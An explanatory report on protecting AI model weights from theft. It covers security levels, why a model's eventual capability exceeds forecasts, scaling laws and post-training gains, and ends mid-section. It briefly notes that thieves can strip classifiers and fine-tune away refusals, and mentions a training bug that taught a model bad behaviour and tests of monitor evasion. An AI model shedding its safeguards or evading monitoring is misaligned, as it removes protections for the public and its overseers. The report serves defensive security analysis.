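# How post-training, scaffolding and run-time compute raise the value of stolen AI model weights above forecasts

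## Why must weights be protected before anyone knows what they can do?

Model weight security is the branch of computer security that deals with the theft of trained AI models. A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a comparatively small amount of software that does arithmetic with them. The developer sets the weights through expensive training, then usually keeps the file private and sells access to the running model. Anyone who copies the file has the model. How hard a developer should work to prevent that depends on what the model can do. But the strongest protections take years to build, while a model's abilities become known only after training, and some of them well after release.

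### What a copied file is worth

To produce text, the software turns the user's words into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication with the weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks a token, appends it and repeats. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. Training repeatedly adjusts each weight to make the right answer slightly more probable. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Those terabytes contain no list of skills, and nobody can determine a model's full abilities from the weights with present methods, so people have to run the model and test it.

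Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), a study of weight theft by a non-profit research organisation in the United States, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a model, someone who already has the weights needs only computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together. An engineer could memorise the architecture, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway. At RAND's price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 figures for models that have since aged, and a thief who wants to improve a stolen model also needs know-how, but the gap between training and running costs explains why RAND focused on protecting the weights.

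A developer also cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights, because the file is on someone else's computers. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had kept from general release. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), they had access for roughly two weeks, and Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of finding out. They never accessed the weights. If they had copied them, Anthropic could not have cut them off. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports of leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

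The file also doesn't include the safeguards that surround a model in service. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 runs behind a broader set of classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation. A thief who took the weights of Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5 without any classifiers. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and this training is part of the weights, but whoever holds the weights can train them further to weaken those refusals.

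### From random numbers to a finished model

Imagine a developer that starts training a model called Alder in January. In the first stage, pre-training, Alder predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and the training software adjusts the weights after every batch. This takes, say, four months on many thousands of chips. Because chips fail, the system saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the current weights, every few hours so that it can resume from the latest one after a breakdown. The January checkpoints produce barely coherent text, but by March every new checkpoint can write fluent prose.

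In May the developer switches to mid-training, a late part of pre-training that uses selected long documents, mathematics and more code. The checkpoint saved at the end of May is the base model. It continues any text it is given, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. The developer archives this file carefully because all later work starts from it.

Post-training begins in June, when the developer fine-tunes Alder on a much smaller set of examples, such as requests paired with good replies, and saves a checkpoint that behaves like an assistant. From July to September, the developer trains Alder with reinforcement learning. Alder attempts programming tasks, mathematics problems and long jobs on a computer, a grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer saves checkpoints throughout so that it can compare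 them and return to an earlier one if necessary. In October it picks one, tests it and releases it. Over the following year it trains the same base model with more reinforcement learning, saves and releases the results as Alder 1.1 and 1.2, and retires the first version but keeps its file in storage.

Developers sometimes return to earlier weights. While training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found a bug in one dataset. Examples meant to teach the model to report bad behaviour were also teaching it to behave badly. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), recounts that the company restarted training from a point before it had used that dataset. This was possible because it still had the earlier weights.

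The stages in Alder's invented calendar follow a realistic order, although real developers overlap or repeat them. It is also realistic that by October the developer has hundreds of files to guard, and that the first useful ones date from the spring, half a year before anyone tested the finished model.

### Five levels of protection, and why the upper ones are slow

RAND consulted experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to sort attackers into five classes of increasing capacity, and matched a security level (SL) to each class. It treats the classes as thresholds along a continuum, so the boundaries between them are approximate.

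| Level | Attacker the level is meant to stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists who try known tricks on many targets |
| SL2 | Professional attackers who take an opportunity but invest little in any one target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

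Most of what separates SL3 from the levels above it can't be bought as a product. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, lists the main steps as isolating systems from external networks, controlling the supply chain more strictly, and restricting what employees can access.

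Each of these measures changes how the company works. Customers expect a model to be online at all hours, which RAND considers a hard constraint on how far a developer can isolate the weights. Supply-chain control has to begin when the company orders its chips and signs contracts with data centres, long before the machines arrive. RAND observes that most uses of the weights do not require permission to read the whole file, so employees could work through interfaces that resist copying. The company would first have to build those interfaces, then rebuild the research tools that were designed for free access. Mehta adds that such measures could slow the development of models, which gives a company racing its competitors a constant reason to delay them.

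If the developer waited for the October tests and learned from them that Alder needs SL4, the work would take years, and every checkpoint would have weaker defences in the meantime. The developer could shut Alder down and lock the files away until the work was done, but then it would get no use from the model. Locking the files away would also protect only against later thefts and would not recover a copy stolen in April. So the developer has to choose the security level, and build most of the defences, before January, when all it knows about Alder is the plan for training it.

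### Protection in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers, at or just below SL3, which is short of the levels meant to stop state attackers. The newspaper attributed the grade to two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the story (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Rosen, speaking on the record, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The grade applies to each company as a whole, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out, so it does not show whether a company guards some of its models better than others.

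Anthropic disputed the characterisation, saying that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise grade, since an outsider who cannot inspect the controls may well place a company half a level too low or too high. It is a much weaker objection to the finding that state attackers could get through, because Anthropic had conceded this four months earlier in its August 2026 Risk Report. There, the company scoped its protections to cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, and excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, is secure against the attackers it excluded. Faisal notes that this admission covers models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which dates from 2025.

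(Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. That is a grade on the company's own scale and has no formal tie to RAND's SL3, though the two exclude roughly the same attackers.)

Under ASL-3, two people must approve access to the weights, staff use hardware security keys, and a cap on outgoing data slows the transfer of terabytes of weights, which makes theft easier to catch. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten such measures and notes that Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them, so outsiders cannot tell how well they hold. Anthropic also expects the weights to become harder to protect, because new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies, and because attackers' skill, which better models raise, grows faster than the defences mature. Its last reason bears directly on the value of the weights, since stealing them becomes more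 attractive as the company makes it harder to misuse its models through ordinary access, by checking customers and obstructing distillation (training another model on their outputs).

OpenAI and Anthropic are both clearly trying to guard against espionage. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", while Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities keep applying to work there. Small groups are a threat too. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).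 Stealing weights would take much more than breaking into a company, but an intelligence service is also far more capable than three people.

RAND wrote in 2024 that adequate security would need investments, "starting today", well beyond what the industry seemed likely to make. Two and a half years later, the leading companies are around the middle of RAND's security scale. This shows how long the work takes at the level of effort companies have chosen so far. Reaching SL4 might not have to take as long, since Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs could do a lot more and that the law should make them.

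### Forecast, measured and elicitable capability

"What Alder can do" has three meanings, and a developer that confuses them will choose the wrong level of protection. The capability forecast is a prediction made before the training run, based on the planned computation and experience with earlier models. The measured capability is what the developer's tests find in the finished model around the time of release, using the prompts, tools and computing budget of the time. The elicitable capability is the most that anyone can get out of the weights, including through further training, with the methods and computing power available at a given date. A thief can keep applying newer methods and more computing power for as long as the stolen copy is worth running.

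A model's forecast, tested and eventual capabilities can differ, as this example with invented numbers shows. In December, before the training run, a developer forecasts that its model, Alder, will manage programming jobs that take a skilled person two hours. Tests the following October show that it can manage five-hour jobs. Two years later, someone with the same weights uses better software, some extra training and cheaper chips to get it to complete two-day jobs. If the developer chose its defences based on the December forecast, it has been relying on them all along to guard weights that could be made to do two-day jobs.

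Let *F* be the forecast capability, *M* the measured capability and *E*(*t*) the capability that can be elicited at date *t*. *F* can be too high or too low. *M* cannot exceed *E* at the release date, barring flukes and faulty tests, because anything a test brings out is something the weights can be made to do. *E*(*t*) can rise but does not fall, provided that people neither forget methods nor lose computing power. So if a thief takes the weights at date *s* and can use them for a period *L*, the most the theft could yield is *E*(*s* + *L*), the value at the end of that period. A particular thief may lack the skill to reach it.

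Measurements of what a model can do have become less reliable. Anthropic's August report describes an internal system, Model 2, that is stronger than Mythos 5 and that the company does not plan to release. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The tests that still show a difference give conflicting results. On a composite capability index, thezvi reports, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead, worth about a month of progress. On a test of how far a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. (The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, so scores on this test do not rise steadily from one model to the next.) Thezvi suspects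 that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic may have left out general skills that its internal work does not need. If that is right, Anthropic or anyone else who had the weights could add the missing skills through later training.

Model 2 will also never have a release date at which to measure it, but its weights still need guarding. When a developer must commit to a level of protection for any model, *F* is the only one of the three quantities that exists. The harm a theft could do depends on *E*(*s* + *L*), which nobody can measure until years after the decision.

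## What can be predicted before a training run?

Before Alder's training begins in January, its developer can forecast quite precisely the average error the base model will make when it predicts text. But the developer needs to know what the model will be able to do. That requires estimating how the error translates into performance on tasks and how much post-training will add, and both estimates are unreliable.

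### The error of a base model

Researchers call this error the loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right next token, averaged over a long text. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, 2.30 if it always gave it one in ten, and zero if it was always certain of it. Developers measure loss on text held out of training, so that a model can't score well by memorising.

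A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as the model and its data grow. The usual form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted this curve to the results:

loss = c + a / N^α + b / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not fully predictable. The term a / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and b / D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The constants a and b set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is roughly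 6 × N × D.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated c = 1.69, a = 406.4, b = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Those values give the following results for three runs of increasing size.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Error from size | Error from data | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |
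| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 |

Each run costs a hundred times as much as the one before and roughly halves the distance to the floor. A developer can do many cheap small runs, fit the five constants, and predict the loss of a run it could afford only once. The constants depend on the data, how text is split into tokens, and the training method, so every developer has to fit its own. They are also easy to get wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated them in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got a floor of 1.82 from the same experiments.

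The best-known forecast of this kind is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on code from the company's internal codebase. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using partial results, and the final loss was very close to it.

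OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method only works for problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. This limits its use for assessing the risk from theft, since the abilities that make a new model more dangerous than its predecessors are often ones that small models lack.

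Loss forecasts have since become more detailed. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports that the whole training loss curve, once normalised, has nearly the same shape for models of different sizes, but only if the developer adjusts the training settings with size in a particular way. A developer who does this can compare a large run with the expected curve while the run is still going.

All of these forecasts assume that the developer knows how it will train the model. When methods improve, a forecast that extends past losses through time can fail badly. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models trained since GPT-3.5, again measured on held-out code of its own. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the independent evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to them. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022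 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives GPT-4's loss as about 0.91 and that of the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics as about 0.76. At the old rate, that drop would have taken nearly seven years, and at the new rate it takes one. (These losses are below the floor of 1.69 in the example above because code is far more predictable than ordinary text.)

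Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, suspects that the break is partly an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it has little held-out data. Thezvi reports both points in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) but doubts that an artefact explains the break. Another concern is that the graph doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, but that change came with GPT-4o, well before the break.

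Prediction is even harder for outsiders, because they often don't know the training compute either. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that this is far less than outside estimates had assumed. Someone who put those estimates into a scaling law with up-to-date constants would have predicted better base models than Anthropic had. Had they also used old constants, the two errors might have cancelled out.

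### From predicting text to doing tasks

The loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. The loss could fall by the same amount whether a model improved slightly at punctuation everywhere or greatly at organic chemistry in a few places.

Performance on tasks with many steps is also hard to predict. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, all of which have to go right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes fewer than one job in a thousand. At 90% per step it finishes 12%, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. The skill at single steps may be improving smoothly, but a developer that counts only finished jobs sees almost no successes in its small models and then a steep climb. It could measure the steps instead, if it knew in advance which steps mattered and how often the model would recover from a mistake.

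Multiple-choice tests add noise of their own, because the loss depends on the probability a model gives the right answer, while the score depends on whether any wrong answer gets a higher probability. A larger model might raise the probability of the right answer from 30% to 40% and that of one wrong answer from 20% to 45%. Its loss on that question would be lower than the smaller model's, but it would now get the question wrong.

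In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy to read or showed no trend. They also found that small changes to the set-up, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could change the pattern completely.

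The 39% comes from small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a leading developer's forecast will be right. A model that is guessing shows no trend, however good the forecasting method is. Forecasters can also predict an average over many tasks much better than any single task, because the quirks of individual tasks partly cancel. Or they can skip the loss and fit a task's accuracy directly to training compute, which has given orderly curves for models of up to 17 billion parameters. At a larger scale, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta forecast its largest model's score on a set of school science questions from runs with about a ten-thousandth of the compute, with help from the results of older models. The forecast was slightly too low.

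These replies show that task forecasts can work if the forecaster chooses the tasks well, but they help less with security. A developer deciding how well to guard Alder cares about a few specific abilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. An average over dozens of tests may hardly move when one of these abilities appears, and the developer can't choose to forecast an easier one instead.

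### Can gains from post-training be forecast?

Everything so far concerns the base model. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, and for this stage researchers have only recently looked for anything like a scaling law. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the question in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share of held-out problems that each model solved. The loss of a base model follows a power law, which keeps falling towards its floor ever more slowly. Khatri and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve with a ceiling suits reinforcement learning better:

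R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (H / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches with unlimited compute. H is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. In an invented example, a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, H is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It would reach 45% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 52.5% after 30,000 and 57% after 90,000. Most of the improvement comes early, but a developer that stopped at 10,000 GPU-hours would miss half of the possible gain.

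Khatri and colleagues found that many choices in the recipe, such as how to normalise the rewards, mostly change B and H, which affect how quickly a model reaches its ceiling. Other choices change the ceiling, A, and a recipe that looks better early on can have a lower ceiling. The ceiling therefore depends on both the weights and the recipe. If someone finds a better recipe next year, the same base model will have a new curve with a higher ceiling, which no one could have estimated from the old curve.

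The extrapolations were accurate but covered short ranges. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the result at 100,000. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000. These are increases by factors of 2 and 2.8, compared with 10,000 in OpenAI's loss forecast. The fit also needs data from the run itself. Alder's developer could use this method in August to forecast September, but in January it would have to borrow the parameters from an earlier model and hope they still applied. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so a good fit on them does not imply a good forecast for hacking or laboratory work.

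Extending past trends did no better than theory. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Someone who had extended the earlier trend from that month would have predicted little more than half of the progress that followed. METR's measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, shows a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. It calls the future pace of progress hard to predict, and considers a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration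 all plausible up to 2030.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published in late November 2026, is a more direct attempt to predict finished models from their base models. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models (ones anyone may download) with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, corrected for differences in how models split text into tokens, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's ECI score from that loss and the release date. Loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in the scores.

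If two base models have the same loss but the finished version of one comes out a year later, the formula predicts that the later model will score 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that pace (interval 35% to 75%) continues even when base models get no better at predicting text.

A developer could make a rough forecast for Alder by putting the loss predicted by a scaling law and the planned release date into Ivanov's formula. The formula is based on only nineteen models, and fitting known scores is easier than predicting unknown ones. The release date also stands in for every improvement that the loss does not capture. Better reinforcement learning is probably the largest of these, but better choices of mid-training data could also contribute. Ivanov isn't sure that the result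 carries over to the leading companies' private models. Still, basing a security plan on the loss alone would mean assuming a yearly gain of zero at fixed loss, which is far outside the interval in these data.

### The dispute over perplexity

This technical question became political in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. The losses of the 13 models came from this post. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. It is the number of equally likely tokens that the model is in effect choosing between, so a loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10.

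Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

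Pachocki argues that a model acquires its intelligence by learning to predict a very large body of text, and that the many techniques developers then apply mostly harness that intelligence. This is a reason to track loss, which measures how well the model predicts text. Loss also remains informative after models approach a perfect score on benchmarks, and it has kept falling, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks that a burst of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027.

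That forecast is about when new abilities will arrive and includes very little about which ones. In a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. OpenAI can now say that groundbreaking mathematics arrived at a loss of about 0.76, but it learned this by training the model.

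Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by its chief science officer. Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But Kaplan objected to using loss as a limit because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. As evidence, Kaplan mainly compared OpenAI's own models by their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Faisal gives the figures.

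| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three losses differ by no more than 0.002, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. If Anthropic's version of the index has the same scale as Epoch's, whose frontier trend is 16.6 points a year, 22 points is about 16 months of progress. Scores rose less across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, from 130 to 133 to 140, again with nearly identical losses. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than the three OpenAI models listed with it but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

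Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". The lower bound is only rough, because a developer can always post-train a good base model badly.

Kaplan also worries that a cap on pre-training alone could push companies towards smaller base models with heavier and possibly less safe reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that, in Anthropic's view, companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A determined company might even manipulate its model's perplexity score. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be arbitrarily capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter.

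OpenAI's record supports both sides, depending on the years. The base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so Don't Worry About the Vase attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Losses fall steeply again from GPT-5.3 onwards. A cap on loss would therefore have slowed progress little in the first period but might slow it a lot now. Ivanov's estimate falls between the two positions. If the open-weight result carried over, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that halving it may still be worthwhile, but a cap would also give companies a reason to put more effort into post-training than they did in the years the estimate is based on.

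Kaplan wants a capability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, instead of a single cap. Auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers. This set of measures is more complete for pacing the frontier, but it comes late for protecting weights, because the post-training score does not exist when Alder's developer has to choose a security level, or in May when it archives the base model. The loss is available by then, but a developer that graded its defences by loss would have guarded GPT-4.5 more closely than o3. It would also have treated the base models of GPT-4o and o3 as equally valuable. They may well have been, to a thief able to repeat the later training, but GPT-4o's loss gave no sign of the 22-point gap between the finished models.

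## How much do tools, scaffolds and light fine-tuning add?

Few organisations could repeat the reinforcement learning that separates o3 from GPT-4o, but many more could connect a model to a web browser, write it a better prompt, fine-tune it for a few days, or wrap it in a scaffold (software that gives it tools, memory and a loop of steps). If these cheap additions help a lot, even a thief with modest resources could get far more out of stolen weights than the developer had forecast for the base model.

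### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts gains on different tests into a common unit, because ten more points on a mathematics test and ten more on a reading test are not the same improvement. The unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement as an enhancement. To measure it, a researcher would train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C and record its score before and after adding the enhancement. The researcher would then estimate C′, the compute that a model of the same family would need to reach the second score without the enhancement. The gain is C′ / C.

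Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for cases in which a small model with an addition, such as a tool or scaffold, beat a larger model without it. They ran no experiments themselves. If the larger model took 20 times as much compute to train, the addition is worth at least a 20-fold increase in training compute.

One of their cases is Toolformer, which fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar, with gains that depended on the task. The fine-tuning used about 262 million tokens, or roughly 10^19 operations at six operations per parameter per token. GPT-J's pre-training took 1.5 × 10^22, so Davidson and colleagues put the fine-tuning at about 0.1% of pre-training compute.

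| Task | Larger model that Toolformer beat | That model's training compute | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts, mathematics, questions about dates | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 3.1 × 10^23 | over 20 |
| Question answering | OPT (66 billion parameters) | 1.1 × 10^23 | over 7 |
| Translation | none | – | about 1 (no gain) |

A small model with a calculator could outperform GPT-3 at arithmetic because learning when to use a calculator is much easier than learning to do arithmetic well.

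The survey sorts such additions into five kinds. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Example | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost of running the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Toolformer | none to over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores a tree of alternative attempts | over 10 on short programs | none | about 80 times |
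| Choice of solution | A fine-tuned copy of the model grades 100 attempts and submits the best | over 26 on mathematics problems | 0.05% | about 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 to over 67 | 10% | unchanged |

Most of the gains in the survey are above 5 and many are above 20. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the same work, gives 5 to 30 as the typical range. It puts the one-time computing cost below 10% of the cost of pre-training in every case, and often below 0.1%, but does not count labour. To train one grader of mathematical solutions, people labelled 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take more than a thousand hours even at five seconds a step.

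The running costs look prohibitive for a company with millions of users, but they matter much less to a thief who wants a few valuable answers.

### How far to trust the numbers

Toolformer is one of two cases in which Davidson and colleagues compared models from different families. GPT-J and GPT-3 differ in more than size, so some of the 20-fold gain may not come from tools. In the comparison for step-by-step prompting, the large model was trained on too little data for its size, which made it easier to beat, and the gains shrank when Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method does well.

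A very large gain can simply mean that extra training compute does little for that task. Fine-tuning on human examples and ratings, the method behind the first ChatGPT-style models, gave a gain of over 3,900 times at following instructions, the skill it trains, but none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to results on one mathematics test and estimated a gain of 1.2 million times from cleaned data plus a majority vote among answers. They called some of these fitted values implausibly high.

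Other problems bias the numbers downwards. Most of the numbers are minimums, and the method can't score an addition that makes a new kind of task possible. A language model on its own cannot run code or operate a computer, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent that can, and the gain is undefined. This gap matters here because hacking largely consists of running code and operating computers.

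Researchers also didn't know how the gains combine. Showing the model a few solved examples was worth 26 times the training compute on one set of tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning was worth 9 times, and grading 100 attempts was worth 26 times. If these gains multiplied, together they would be worth more than 6,000 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but found few papers that measured techniques both separately and together.

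These results also come from models from 2023 and earlier. Developers now train models to follow instructions and reason at length before releasing them, so a thief could add those gains to a stolen base model but not to a finished one, which already has them.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should treat any measurement of dangerous abilities as a lower bound. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, drew on their survey. It says that 16 methods generally used less than 1% of pre-training compute but improved models about as much as a fivefold increase in that compute would, and that policy may need to anticipate such improvements. This understates the survey's results, in which most methods matched more than a fivefold increase and some more than a twentyfold increase. The 2026 edition describes such techniques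 as a growing source of progress.

### A forecast with stolen models in mind

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, March 2024) tried to estimate how fast such gains accumulate as people invent new techniques. The three did the work for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, because, they said, any assessment of an open, leaked or stolen model has to allow for later additions.

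They listed about 20 techniques by date, guessed how much each would gain on an "average task", and discounted that gain for overlap with earlier techniques. For example, they gave the tools of 2021 a combined gain of 9 and Toolformer a gain of 7. Because Toolformer overlaps with those earlier tools, they multiplied 9 by 7^0.3 (about 1.8), for a total of about 16. By late 2023 their totals were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools.

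They combined the five kinds by counting the largest total in full, raising the second largest to the power 0.6, the third to 0.6², and so on. This gives an overall gain of about 45,000-fold, whereas plain multiplication would give more than 800 million. The gain grew tenfold a year, so each year's new techniques would improve the same base model as much as ten times more training compute.

The 0.6 is a guess. Other values they considered defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, give trends between 0.6 and 1.6 orders of magnitude a year. For a thief who can use the weights for two years, the gain would be between 16-fold and 1,600-fold.

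Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the central number too seriously. Newer techniques use more run-time compute, which inflates the trend, while techniques that they missed or could not quantify deflate it. They expected these errors to roughly cancel. Their historical data also come from successive base models, and a single old model can be improved only so far. They doubted that any additions could bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level at competitive programming.

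They advised against using compute-equivalents for long-term forecasts and recommended instead holding a base model fixed, adding techniques, and tracking its raw scores. Researchers have since done much of this for scaffolds.

### The same model in different scaffolds

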